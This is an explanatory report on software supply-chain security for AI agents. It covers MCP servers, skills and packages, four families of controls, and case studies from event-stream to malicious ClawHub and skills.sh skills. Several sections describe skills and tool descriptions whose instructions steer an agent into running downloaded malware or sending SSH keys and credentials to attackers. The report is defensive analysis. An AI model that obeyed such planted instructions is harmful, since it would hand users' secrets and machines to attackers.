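# Adoption of software supply-chain security controls for AI agents

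## What software does an AI agent rely on, and which controls protect it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as editing files, running commands or querying a database on a person's behalf. Almost no developer writes all the software an agent needs. An agent's software supply chain is everything between the source code and the program a user runs, including borrowed libraries (dependencies), the systems that build releases and the sites that distribute them. Anyone who can tamper with one part of this chain can reach the users further along. Supply-chain security controls make such tampering harder, expose it or limit the damage.

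Most of these measures are older than agents. Developers of ordinary software have had digital signatures and sandboxes for decades but have used them very unevenly, so the existence of a control is little evidence that it protects anyone. Where the controls would have to act depends on what ends up on a developer's machine.

### One developer's setup

In a hypothetical but ordinary setup, a developer installs Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and adds a tool server that runs on her laptop, another that runs elsewhere, and a skill for filling in PDF forms.

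A package is a versioned unit of software that a tool such as npm or pip downloads and installs. A registry is a service that hosts packages or other agent software, or lists where to find them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which agents discover and use tools that other people wrote. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and it has become the de facto standard for this purpose, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the protocol. The official overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), uses the term "server" wherever the program runs. For example, the filesystem server runs on the user's own machine, while Sentry, a company that tracks errors in software, runs its server on its own platform. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes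 with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task.

| Component | What arrives on the laptop | Who published it | What it can read | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, through npm | A compiled program | Anthropic | Whatever the developer's account can read | During installation, then in every session |
| Filesystem server (local) | An npm package and its dependencies | The MCP project and the authors of the dependencies | The same, unless something confines it | From its launch until the agent disconnects it |
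| Sentry server (remote) | Tool descriptions and results, no program | Sentry | What the agent sends, and the Sentry data that the login covers | On Sentry's machines, when the agent calls it |
| PDF skill | A text file, perhaps scripts | Whoever uploaded the folder | Whatever the agent can read | When the agent loads the text or runs a script |

According to Anthropic's setup guide, the npm package for Claude Code pulls in the compiled program through a second package, specific to the operating system and processor, and a postinstall step links it into place. This step is an install script, which is code in a package that runs automatically during installation, before the developer has started anything. Once installed, Claude Code checks for updates at startup and while it runs, downloads them in the background and switches to the new version at the next start. Unless the developer turns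 this off, her decision to install Claude Code also covers every later release.

Developers install local MCP servers even less formally. The server's documentation gives a launch command, typically one that begins with npx, a tool that fetches a package from npm if it isn't already installed and runs it immediately. Anthropic's guide to MCP servers tells users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it, and points them to a directory of connectors that Anthropic has reviewed. A local server runs with the same privileges as the agent, and the Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls for agents to warn users about this. A server meant to read project files can therefore also read the developer's SSH keys, the files that log her in to other machines.

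A remote server is safer in one respect, because there is no program to install. But each tool on a server comes with a written description of what it does and when to use it. The agent collects these descriptions from all its servers and passes them to the model, which uses them to choose its actions. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, points out that the operator of a remote server can change the descriptions at will, whereas a local server changes only through a package update. The update gives the developer a chance to review what changed, though Schneider adds that few people do.

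Some setups include other components. Developers who build their own agent will probably start from a framework, a package of ready-made code for connecting a model to tools. Those who run a model on their own hardware download a model file, often many gigabytes of numbers, from someone else's account. Code editors accept extensions, some of which are agents themselves. All of these reach the machine by much the same routes as the four components above.

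### Why a skill is an odd kind of package

A skill requires only one file, a plain-text document named SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for the skill, and opens scripts or reference files only if it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that Anthropic's own agents load the names and descriptions into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user request. The model therefore reads a few words from each installed skill's author in every session, whether or not anyone uses the skill.

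Malware scanners examine code, which is where an attack in an ordinary package has to be, but a skill can carry an attack in its plain-language instructions. The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills in February 2026 and found some whose "prerequisites" section contained instructions for the agent to download a password-protected archive and run the program inside. An attacker on npm would have put these steps in an install script. Tool descriptions on MCP servers can carry attacks in the same way. Li and Gao (2025) showed in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* that a description alone can steer a model towards reading a file of credentials, with no malicious code on the server.

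An npm install script normally runs with the full rights of the user who typed the command, and attackers have exploited this for years. Snyk therefore overstates the difference between skills and traditional packages when it says that skills inherit everything the agent may do, while packages run in isolated contexts. Skills differ because a model reads them and decides what to do, so the same text can be harmless in one session and dangerous in the next. Nobody can determine whether a skill is safe by inspecting the file alone.

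Ordinary software can also do more harm if it is compromised when an agent is using it. Li and Gao note that desktop agents inherit the privileges of the user who installed them, and an agent usually needs logins and API keys as well to be useful. It can also install more packages without being asked, so a user who would have questioned an unfamiliar package name may never see it. The four agent applications that Li and Gao examined (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop) ask the user to confirm each tool call by default. Li and Gao also describe an auto-run mode that skips this confirmation, which would appeal to users tired of repeated prompts.

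### Four families of control

A signature lets users check who signed a file and whether it has changed since. The publisher computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Keyless signing, a newer method, replaces the long-lived key with a short-lived certificate tied to a login or a build workflow. For each version of Claude Code, Anthropic signs a list of checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from the files, so one signature covers every file on the list. The PDF skill's format has no field for a signature, and the author's name is free text that anyone can fill in, but the publisher could still sign the archive or repository that contains the skill. The Sentry server involves no program file to sign, so the developer relies on a secure connection to Sentry's web address. A signature doesn't show that software is harmless, because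 criminals can also sign malware.

Registry checks determine whether a piece of software may appear in a catalogue. npm hosts the code of the filesystem server, while the official MCP Registry holds metadata that points to code hosted elsewhere, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. If a publisher lists an npm package there, the registry checks that the server name inside the package matches the listing, according to the project's page on Model Context Protocol package types. This prevents people from listing someone else's package under a name of their own choosing, but it does not involve anyone reading the code. At the time of Snyk's scan, publishers on ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills of the open-source agent OpenClaw, needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old.

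If the filesystem server turns out to be malicious anyway, runtime confinement limits what it can do. The usual method is a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. The operating system or the agent has to impose these restrictions from outside the server. Some local servers restrict themselves to a set of allowed directories, which protects against mistaken requests from the model, but a malicious server can ignore its own restrictions. A sandbox on the laptop also has no effect on the Sentry server, which runs on somebody else's computer.

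When an agent connects to a remote server, the developer's protection depends on establishing who is calling and with what authority. Claude Code can connect through OAuth, a login procedure that gives the agent a token for particular permissions, or with a static credential, a long-lived secret such as an API key that works for whoever holds it. The MCP security guidance recommends that agents begin with few permissions and request more when a task needs them, since a thief who obtains a broad token can immediately use all of its permissions. Schneider adds that the protocol does not by itself identify the user behind a request, so a server with wide privileges may use them for the wrong person.

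Identity matters on the publishing side too. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations, who identified workload identity, an identity issued to a running program, as a central gap. If nobody can establish which program ran a build, a signed statement about where the build came from gives little assurance. Ten people are too few to generalise from, but the dependence they describe follows logically. A weakness in one family of controls can make the records produced by another meaningless.

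### Four steps of adoption

Industry adoption of a control can mean at least four things. The control may be available for publishers to use, publishers may be using it, a person or program on the receiving end may check the result, or a failed check may block installation, execution or connection. Only blocking is enforcement. A failed check that produces only a log entry or a warning the user can dismiss belongs to the third category.

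How many of the steps are completed for Claude Code depends on how a developer installs it. Anthropic signs its releases, which completes the first two. On Debian or Ubuntu, installing through apt, the system's package manager, completes the other two automatically, because apt checks the signature and the update fails if the signing key is missing. A developer who downloads the program directly on the same system has to import Anthropic's key, compare its fingerprint, run a command to check the signed list and then compare the checksum by hand. Even when the signature is valid, the checking tool prints a warning that the key lacks a trusted certification, which Anthropic's guide tells readers to expect. Nothing enforces these manual checks, and it is doubtful that many people complete them.

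The steps need some adapting for the other families. Confinement is mainly up to the agent's maker, who can ship a sandbox and either switch it on or leave that to the customer. Under the MCP security guidance, an agent that offers one-click installation of local servers "must" show the user the exact command and obtain approval, but it only "should" run the server in a sandbox, so a maker can follow every mandatory rule in that passage without confining anything. For registry checks, the registry operator does the checking and blocking, and users seldom see either. For identity, the server that receives a call has to reject a token that is invalid or insufficient for the request.

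### What a percentage counts

Two people who agree on the step can still report very different levels of adoption for the same registry. Suppose a registry lists 100 packages. One company publishes ten of them, signs everything and releases each package 18 times a year. The other 90 packages come from 90 individuals, who sign nothing and release twice a year. The company's packages account for 950,000 of the year's one million downloads.

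| Unit counted | Signed | Total | Share signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Uploads in the year | 180 | 360 | 50% |
| Downloads in the year | 950,000 | 1,000,000 | 95% |
| Publishers | 1 | 91 | about 1% |

Every figure in the table is correct. The share of downloads best reflects a typical installation, though automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of downloads doesn't equal the number of people. The share of packages includes abandoned projects that nobody installs, which is useful because an agent that searches for a package by description could well choose one of them. Adoption can also be counted by organisation. If 50 firms use this registry, 45 may have at least one signed package somewhere while only one has configured its installer to reject unsigned ones. A survey could then report adoption as 90% or 2%, depending on how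 it worded the question.

Counts of malicious software have the same problem. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) collects several for OpenClaw's marketplace in early 2026. The firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed, or 12%. By mid-February it reported 824, but the marketplace had grown past 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen below 8% even though the count had more than doubled. Antiy CERT counted 1,184 in the historical repository, so its figure has yet another denominator. Snyk counted each combination of author and skill once, regardless of versions, so a malicious skill republished under a new name counted twice. Snyk's article reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads. Its headline gives 1,467, which is the number of skills with a security flaw of any kind, including API keys left in by mistake.

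## How did earlier software supply-chain compromises get through?

npm, the registry that supplies Claude Code and many MCP servers, has carried compromised packages for years, and the people responsible for them have often published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Other well-documented cases come from PyPI, the main registry for Python, and from commercial software.

A software release normally goes through three stages before it reaches users. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, accepts changes to the source code. A build system tests the code and turns it into a package. A person or an automated workflow then uses a credential to upload the package. Attackers have broken in at each stage. Since September 2025, some of their malware has also automatically stolen the credentials for the next attack.

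### Attackers who became maintainers

In 2018 the programmer Dominic Tarr owned 422 packages on npm. One was event-stream, a toolkit for processing streams of data. He had barely worked on it in two years, although 3,931 other packages used it. A stranger called right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave them full publishing rights. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reconstructs how the package was then backdoored.

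On 9 September right9ctrl released version 3.3.6 of event-stream, which added a dependency called flatmap-stream. The dependency was harmless then, so even a careful reviewer would have found nothing wrong. A week later right9ctrl removed it in version 4.0.0, and the newest source code looked clean. But anyone still on version 3.3.6 kept the dependency, and on 5 October a new release of flatmap-stream added malicious code, which installers accepted as a routine update. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* gives only the September date and apparently doesn't distinguish the harmless release from the malicious one.

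The target was Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The malicious code used the description of the project that included it as a decryption key, so it worked only inside Copay. In the finished app, it copied the private keys of accounts that held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. Copay shipped the code in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0.

The attack was discovered by chance, because its code called an outdated encryption function that produced a warning in nodemon, a popular development tool. A developer reported the warning on 29 October, and another user recognised it as a sign of an attack on 20 November. npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, after 52 days and, by Snyk's count, 8 million downloads.

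Signing would not have helped, because Tarr had voluntarily given right9ctrl the publishing rights, so right9ctrl could have signed every release with a valid key. A sandbox around the installation would not have done much either, because the theft took place inside the wallet, which needs both its private keys and a network connection to work. Only a sandbox that gave each dependency its own permissions could have kept flatmap-stream away from those keys.

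xz Utils, a compression library in nearly every Linux system, was compromised in a similar way in 2024, after much longer preparation. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in late 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed the overworked maintainer to share the job, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Jia Tan was entitled to sign the release, so its signature was valid.

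About five weeks later Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. By then the backdoor was mostly in test versions and frequently updated editions of Linux, and had reached few production servers.

A provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source repository and build workflow produced a release, might have exposed one weakness in the xz attack. A script that activated the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, so an attestation for that archive would have been hard to obtain. Jia Tan could have responded by adding the script to the repository too, where somebody would have been more likely to read it.

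### Compromised build systems

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring company networks. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence got into SolarWinds' build system and installed malware there. Whenever an Orion build began, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original when the build finished. SolarWinds' developers saw nothing unusual in their source code, and the company signed the finished update with its real certificate.

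Customers began receiving the infected updates in March 2020. Up to 18,000 organisations installed one, and the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye found the backdoor that December while investigating a theft from its own network. For about nine months, every customer who checked the signature found it valid and installed the backdoor anyway. An independent build from the same source code would have produced a different program, but few vendors offered customers that comparison.

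Open-source projects often build their releases with GitHub workflows. A workflow is a script that runs on a temporary machine when something happens in a project, such as a stranger submitting a pull request (a proposed change to the code). In December 2024, an attacker targeted ultralytics, a Python image-recognition library with tens of millions of downloads. The attacker hid shell commands in the name of a branch, and a workflow executed them. Two releases on PyPI then contained a cryptocurrency miner. The first stayed up for roughly twelve hours, until users noticed that their processors were running at full capacity.

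Two days later, after the build system had been repaired, two more malicious releases appeared. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) notes that the first pair had come through the project's own workflow, but the attacker uploaded the second pair with an API token that nobody had revoked.

The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, is the best documented of this kind. TanStack's *Postmortem* sets out the sequence for 11 May 2026:

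1. The attacker opened a pull request. A workflow that measures package size ran automatically and executed the proposed code.
2. This code wrote malicious files to a cache, a store of downloaded files that the project's workflows share to save time. The attacker then emptied the pull request and closed it.
3. Nearly eight hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. The release workflow started, loaded the poisoned cache and ran the malware.
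4. The malware searched the machine's memory for the short-lived token that the workflow was entitled to request, and used it to upload packages directly to npm.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. TanStack had adopted trusted publishing, which lets a registered build workflow upload a release with its own short-lived identity instead of a stored token. The attacker didn't need a stored npm token, and there was none to steal. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the malicious releases carried valid provenance because they came from TanStack's repository and workflow, and calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm. Santos-Grueiro counts, in advisories up to September 2026, 119 malicious npm versions across 46 packages that attackers published through a project's own trusted publisher. TanStack's 84 versions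 probably make up most of them.

TanStack's developers had tried to keep untrusted code in the package-size workflow in a job with read-only permissions, but this setting does not restrict writes to the cache. An outside researcher posted a full analysis about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alarm of its own, and it credits the quick discovery partly to a mistake by the attacker, whose malware broke the project's tests. Removal took longer because npm does not let maintainers withdraw packages that others depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff while the files remained installable.

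Requiring a person to approve each release might have stopped the TanStack compromise. TanStack lists the lack of this review among its lessons, since any code running in a trusted workflow can request a token and publish. Restricting which workflows may write to the shared cache would have stopped the attack earlier.

### Stolen publishing credentials

The attack on eslint-scope in July 2018 was simpler than these operations. A maintainer of ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, had reused a password on several sites. ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018) concludes that the attacker presumably found the password in a data breach at another service. The maintainer had not turned on two-factor authentication, so the attacker needed only the password to get into the account.

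The attacker first published a malicious version of a related package, withdrew it after 36 minutes, and then published eslint-scope 3.7.2 at 10:40 UTC. An install script sent the attacker each user's .npmrc file, where npm keeps its access tokens. A user reported the release 37 minutes later, and npm removed it at 12:37. Node Weekly's *A High Level Post Mortem of the eslint-scope Security Incident* quotes npm's estimate that about 4,500 accounts could have lost tokens in that time. That evening npm revoked every access token on the registry issued before 12:30 UTC. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen tokens.

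Better defences existed by August 2025, when attackers compromised Nx, a build tool with around six million installations a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's account, explains how the attacker put shell commands in the title of a pull request. A workflow meant to validate titles executed the commands, which then started the project's publishing workflow with a malicious script. The script stole the npm token stored there. The repository still had GitHub's old default of read and write access for workflows. GitHub had tightened the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories.

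The attacker entered through Nx's build system, as in the TanStack compromise, but used the stolen token to upload the packages from outside it. The packages therefore lacked the provenance attestations that Nx releases normally carried, which helped the Nx team establish that they had not come from its own workflow. Users were still exposed, because npm accepted the packages and installers fetched them despite the missing attestations. Nx had completed the second of the four adoption steps, but nobody had completed the fourth.

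The malicious Nx versions were available for about four hours in total. An install script collected passwords and keys and posted them in public GitHub repositories under the victims' own accounts. Thousands of these repositories appeared, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. GitHub did not hide them until 9:05 UTC the next day, more than ten hours after the first malicious release.

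Axios, a library that programs use to send web requests, has over 100 million downloads a week. Its lead maintainer had switched on two-factor authentication and set up trusted publishing for the current version. The attacker targeted him personally. According to his account, reproduced in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, with fake profiles of staff and other open-source maintainers, and then to a video meeting. During the call, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The update he installed was a remote-access trojan, malware that gives an outsider control of the machine. The news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library, reported that Google has linked the campaign to a North Korean group.

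On 31 March 2026, the attacker published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 about forty minutes later. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) compared 1.14.1 with its legitimate predecessor and found identical source code. The attacker had only added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, which axios never used and whose install script downloaded another trojan. Trusted publishing had no effect because the account could still publish without going through the workflow.

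Other people reported the compromise within about an hour, but the attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account to delete their reports. A second maintainer lacked the permissions to lock the account out, so he warned users publicly and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15. Mistakes in the malware reduced the damage. On Windows the trojan never started its main function, and on Linux it crashed in containers, the isolated environments where most automated builds run.

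npm signs every release with a key of its own, whoever uploaded it, so this signature would have been no obstacle to an attacker who held the account. Missing provenance was a better clue, as with Nx. A cooldown, an installer's rule that refuses releases younger than a set age, would have needed no clue at all. The malicious releases in the 12 stolen-credential incidents that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so waiting a day avoids most of them. The rule depends on somebody else installing or inspecting the release first.

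### Worms

npm could afford to revoke every token in 2018 partly because the attacker had to exploit the stolen ones by hand. The malware called Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, removed this delay. When it finds an npm token on an infected machine, it looks up the other packages that the token can publish, adds itself to them and uploads new versions. Everyone who installs one of those packages may then spread it further. The first wave hit npm in September 2025 and infected hundreds of packages, among them a widely used one for handling colours.

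A second wave began on 24 November 2025. The attacker got in through a workflow at PostHog, an analytics software company, using the same kind of unsafe pull-request trigger as in the Nx attack. PostHog's infected packages were online from 04:11 to 09:30 UTC, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* reports that seventeen infected packages from Postman, which makes tools for testing web services, were available for about six hours. Trigger.dev, a software company that was also infected, counted more than 500 packages and 25,000 repositories affected by the wave. It learned of its own infection when dozens of code changes suddenly appeared under one engineer's name.

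Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* analysed the records that the worm left in public repositories. Two packages accounted for over 60% of infections, so removing them slowed the worm quickly. Only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines, and most of the rest were on automated build systems. In 99% of cases, the malware started from an install script that runs before the package is installed. If those machines had blocked install scripts, nearly all of the infections would have failed. An attacker can get around such a block by putting the malicious code in the package itself, as in event-stream, but the code then runs only when somebody uses the package.

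The worm also spread beyond npm. An automatic mirror copied one infected package to Maven Central, the main registry for Java, and a stolen key let the attacker publish a malicious extension for code editors. Wiz confirmed infections from the extension but saw no active spread in either place.

Removing the malicious packages did not invalidate the stolen credentials. About a week after the outbreak, over 60% of the leaked npm tokens that Wiz examined still worked. In May 2026, the TanStack malware ran on build machines at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company believed it had replaced every exposed credential but had missed one. Within three days an attacker was using it to copy the company's code, and a ransom demand followed. Grafana Labs refused to pay, froze non-critical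 changes for over a week, and reviewed 1,200 repositories for tampering.

### Which control could have broken which chain

GitHub studied these attacks and concluded that no single security feature can stop them, because each attack combines several weaknesses. The cases above support this conclusion and also show that the controls are far from interchangeable.

| What failed | Signatures and provenance | Registry rules | Confinement | Identity and credentials | Cooldown of a few days |
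|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer role (event-stream, xz) | No, the attacker could sign; provenance might have exposed the xz archive | No, the attacker had publishing rights | Only if each dependency had its own permissions | No, the attacker's logins were genuine | No, both attacks lasted over a month |
| Build system (SolarWinds, ultralytics, TanStack) | No, the SolarWinds signatures and TanStack provenance were valid | A person's approval of each release might have stopped TanStack | Partly, by isolating the cache and limiting the build machine's network access | No for TanStack, whose token was already short-lived | Yes, except for SolarWinds |
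| Publishing credential (eslint-scope, Nx, axios) | Yes for Nx and axios 1.14.1, if installers had required the usual provenance | Refusing uploads from outside the workflow would have stopped Nx | Yes for the install scripts, if they could not reach credentials or the network | A second factor for eslint-scope, no stored token for Nx; axios had both for its current version | Yes |
| Stolen tokens that spread a worm (Shai-Hulud) | Only for packages that normally carried provenance | Approval of each release would have slowed the spread | Yes, blocking install scripts would have stopped 99% of recorded infections in November 2025 | Yes, short-lived credentials leave little to steal | Yes |

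A "yes" in the table applies only to the attack as it happened. For example, if a missing attestation had blocked the axios release, the attacker, who controlled the maintainer's account, might have been able to change the project's publishing settings.

### What carries over to agents

Companies that make AI agents install other people's packages, as other software companies do. On 31 March 2026, a workflow that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications, including the coding agent Codex, downloaded and ran the malicious version of axios. The workflow had access to the signing certificate, which an attacker could have used to sign a fake Codex that would pass a user's signature check. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that the malware probably failed to copy the certificate because of the order in which the job's steps ran. OpenAI replaced the certificate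 anyway, so all its Mac users had to update.

When a developer launches a local MCP server through npx, npm also fetches the server's dependencies. It normally picks the newest compatible versions unless the server's author has fixed exact ones. During the three hours on 31 March, a first launch of any server that accepted new 1.x releases of axios could have installed the trojan. An attacker can also use the agent on the machine. The Nx malware searched for sensitive data itself and also tried to use AI tools it found on victims' computers, including Claude and Gemini.

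All these attackers delivered their malware as code, so these cases don't show how well the same controls would work against harmful instructions in a skill. They do show that an unfinished rollout can leave a company exposed. OpenAI traced the axios incident to a workflow that referred to an outside component by a movable label instead of a fixed version and had no minimum age for new packages. It then began introducing a minimum age across the company. Six weeks later, the TanStack malware ran on two employees' computers and stole credentials from code repositories that also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the new settings would have prevented the download, but they had not yet reached those two computers.

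## How has agent software been attacked so far?

Attackers have targeted agent software in two ways. Some took over a package or extension that developers already relied on, so that a routine update delivered malware. Others published new malicious packages or extensions, often under names close to popular ones, for people or agents to install. Checking who published a file can expose a takeover, but it does little against attackers who publish malware from their own accounts.

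### Hijacked packages

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface, and much agent software depends on it. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. The maintainers believed the attackers had stolen the publishing token through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. One version ran it whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions the same day.

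MemTensor makes memory software for agents. Before the agent handles a prompt, a plugin looks up relevant notes from earlier sessions. In September 2026 attackers added a credential stealer called sckit to two MemTensor packages, an npm plugin for OpenClaw and a Python package named MemoryOS. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) collects the findings of four security companies. One of them, SafeDep, concluded that the attacker pushed commits that made MemTensor's release workflows expose their publishing tokens. With trusted publishing, there would have been no stored token to steal. But an attacker who can change a release workflow can probably also publish through it. The TanStack attacker published through a release workflow without even being able to change it.

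The npm plugin launched sckit when the agent's gateway started and whenever the plugin recalled a memory. During recall, it also passed the user's prompt to the malware. The Python package launched sckit as soon as a program imported it. Sckit searched for npm, PyPI, GitHub and GitLab tokens, cloud and SSH keys, and database passwords, and it contained templates for copying itself into other packages and workflows. When The Hacker News published its article on 23 September, the malicious npm versions were still available, and nobody had established whether the attack had reached packages outside MemTensor. Malicious releases (0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25) alternated with clean ones (0.1.22 and 0.1.24), so a user's exposure depended on the exact version.

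Two months later an attacker hijacked agent-framework, the main package of Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents in Python. According to Read's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026), version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, and neither was available by about 21:30. Five days later, KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted that Microsoft had not explained how the hijacking happened. The project's GitHub repository had no release numbered 1.26.1, and the upload lacked the source archive and matching core package that normally come out with each version. Read infers that someone may have built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI.

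Each malicious version placed a small .pth file among Python's installed packages. Python runs import lines in such files every time it starts. Endor Labs, a security company quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), pointed out that even running pip, Python's installer, would set off the credential stealer. The second version used different file names, so a defender who searched only for the first version's files would have missed the second.

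The stealer took saved passwords and keys from files and from the settings of running programs. It also requested new credentials from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A cloud server or build machine can often request a short-lived token using only its identity as that machine, and malware running on it can do the same. Replacing stored secrets after the attack therefore doesn't cover everything the attacker may have obtained. Even short-lived credentials offer only limited protection while the malware is running.

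Blocking install scripts would have prevented nearly all the recorded Shai-Hulud infections of November 2025, but it would not have stopped sckit or the agent-framework stealer. Sckit ran at agent start, at memory recall or on import, and the agent-framework stealer ran every time Python started. A one-day cooldown on new releases would have kept out the malicious agent-framework versions, which were available for less than an hour. It is less clear that a cooldown would have stopped sckit, because its npm versions were still available when the warnings appeared. A sandbox with a short list of permitted network addresses might have worked against both attacks. The agent-framework stealer sent stolen data to webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests, which few production agents have any reason to contact.

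### The altered Claude Code extension

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs a marketplace for extensions. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace delivered a modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. The attacker hijacked the extension without needing Anthropic's publishing account.

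Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company it used for training and running models. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the key gave access to old agent traces, which are records of what Cursor's coding agent had read and done, mostly in 2025. Some traces still contained API credentials, which the attackers used to enter other Cursor systems, where they found another credential. According to Cursor's statement in Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026), that credential let them place altered copies of the Claude Code extension directly on the cache that supplies the marketplace.

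A developer could have chosen the right extension from the right publisher in the editor's marketplace and still received malware. If the editor had required a signature that only Anthropic could produce, the altered files would have failed the check, so a publisher's signature would have been far more useful here than against event-stream or xz. Coding agents also add a risk of their own, because their traces can preserve any password that appeared in a session. In this attack, some of those passwords still worked long afterwards.

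The modified extension sent the attacker the computer's name, the user's Git email address and the names of environment variables, but not their values. It then tried to add the attacker's SSH key and open a tunnel for remote login, but mistakes in the code made this fail on most machines unless the user had started Cursor with administrator rights. The malware still installed background scripts outside the extension's folder, and Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove them. The first notice named one malicious version, but CyberSec24 reports two.

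### Malicious listings

The first malicious MCP server that researchers reported in real use was postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had not published it. Fifteen versions worked as advertised before version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, added a line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an address its developer controlled. The package had roughly 1,500 downloads a week. The developer didn't have to steal credentials, because users had installed the server and connected it to their email themselves. A sandbox would have given limited protection, since the server needed to read and send messages to work.

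Attackers have published malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. *ClawHavoc* (2026), from the security company Koi, describes how Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited every skill on the site with help from his own OpenClaw agent. He confirmed that 341 were malicious, and 335 of those appeared to belong to a single campaign. ClawHub had not yet begun scanning skills at the time.

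The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation and relied on a fake prerequisite that users had to install first, a trick Snyk also found. On Windows, the prerequisite was a password-protected archive containing a trojan that records keystrokes. Antivirus software generally can't scan inside such archives. On a Mac, users had to paste a script into the terminal, and the script downloaded Atomic macOS Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The malware steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi lists 111 fake cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills with names that were near-misspellings of ClawHub. After two more weeks of scanning, Koi had also found fake security scanners.

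The fake prerequisite remained the standard method. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for detection tools, includes 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and 607 of them used this method. The malware is hosted on another website, so a scan of the skill's folder finds only instructions and a link. Confining the agent helps if the agent follows the instructions itself, but not if it relays them to the user, who then pastes the command into an ordinary terminal.

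Six of Koi's 341 skills worked differently from the rest. Two contained a working search tool for prediction markets, with a backdoor about 180 lines into the code that opened during a normal search. Someone who reviewed only the setup instructions would have missed it. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, where users keep their keys, to an outside address.

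Some attackers have also published harmless skills and made them malicious later, much as in the flatmap-stream attack. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported a campaign that the research group Zenity Labs had found on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left them harmless until they had accumulated installs. Then they added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and package-registry tokens and send them to the attackers. A review at the time of listing would have found nothing. A cooldown would help only if it started from a skill's latest change rather than its first appearance. Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty names, which it believes attackers were keeping for later.

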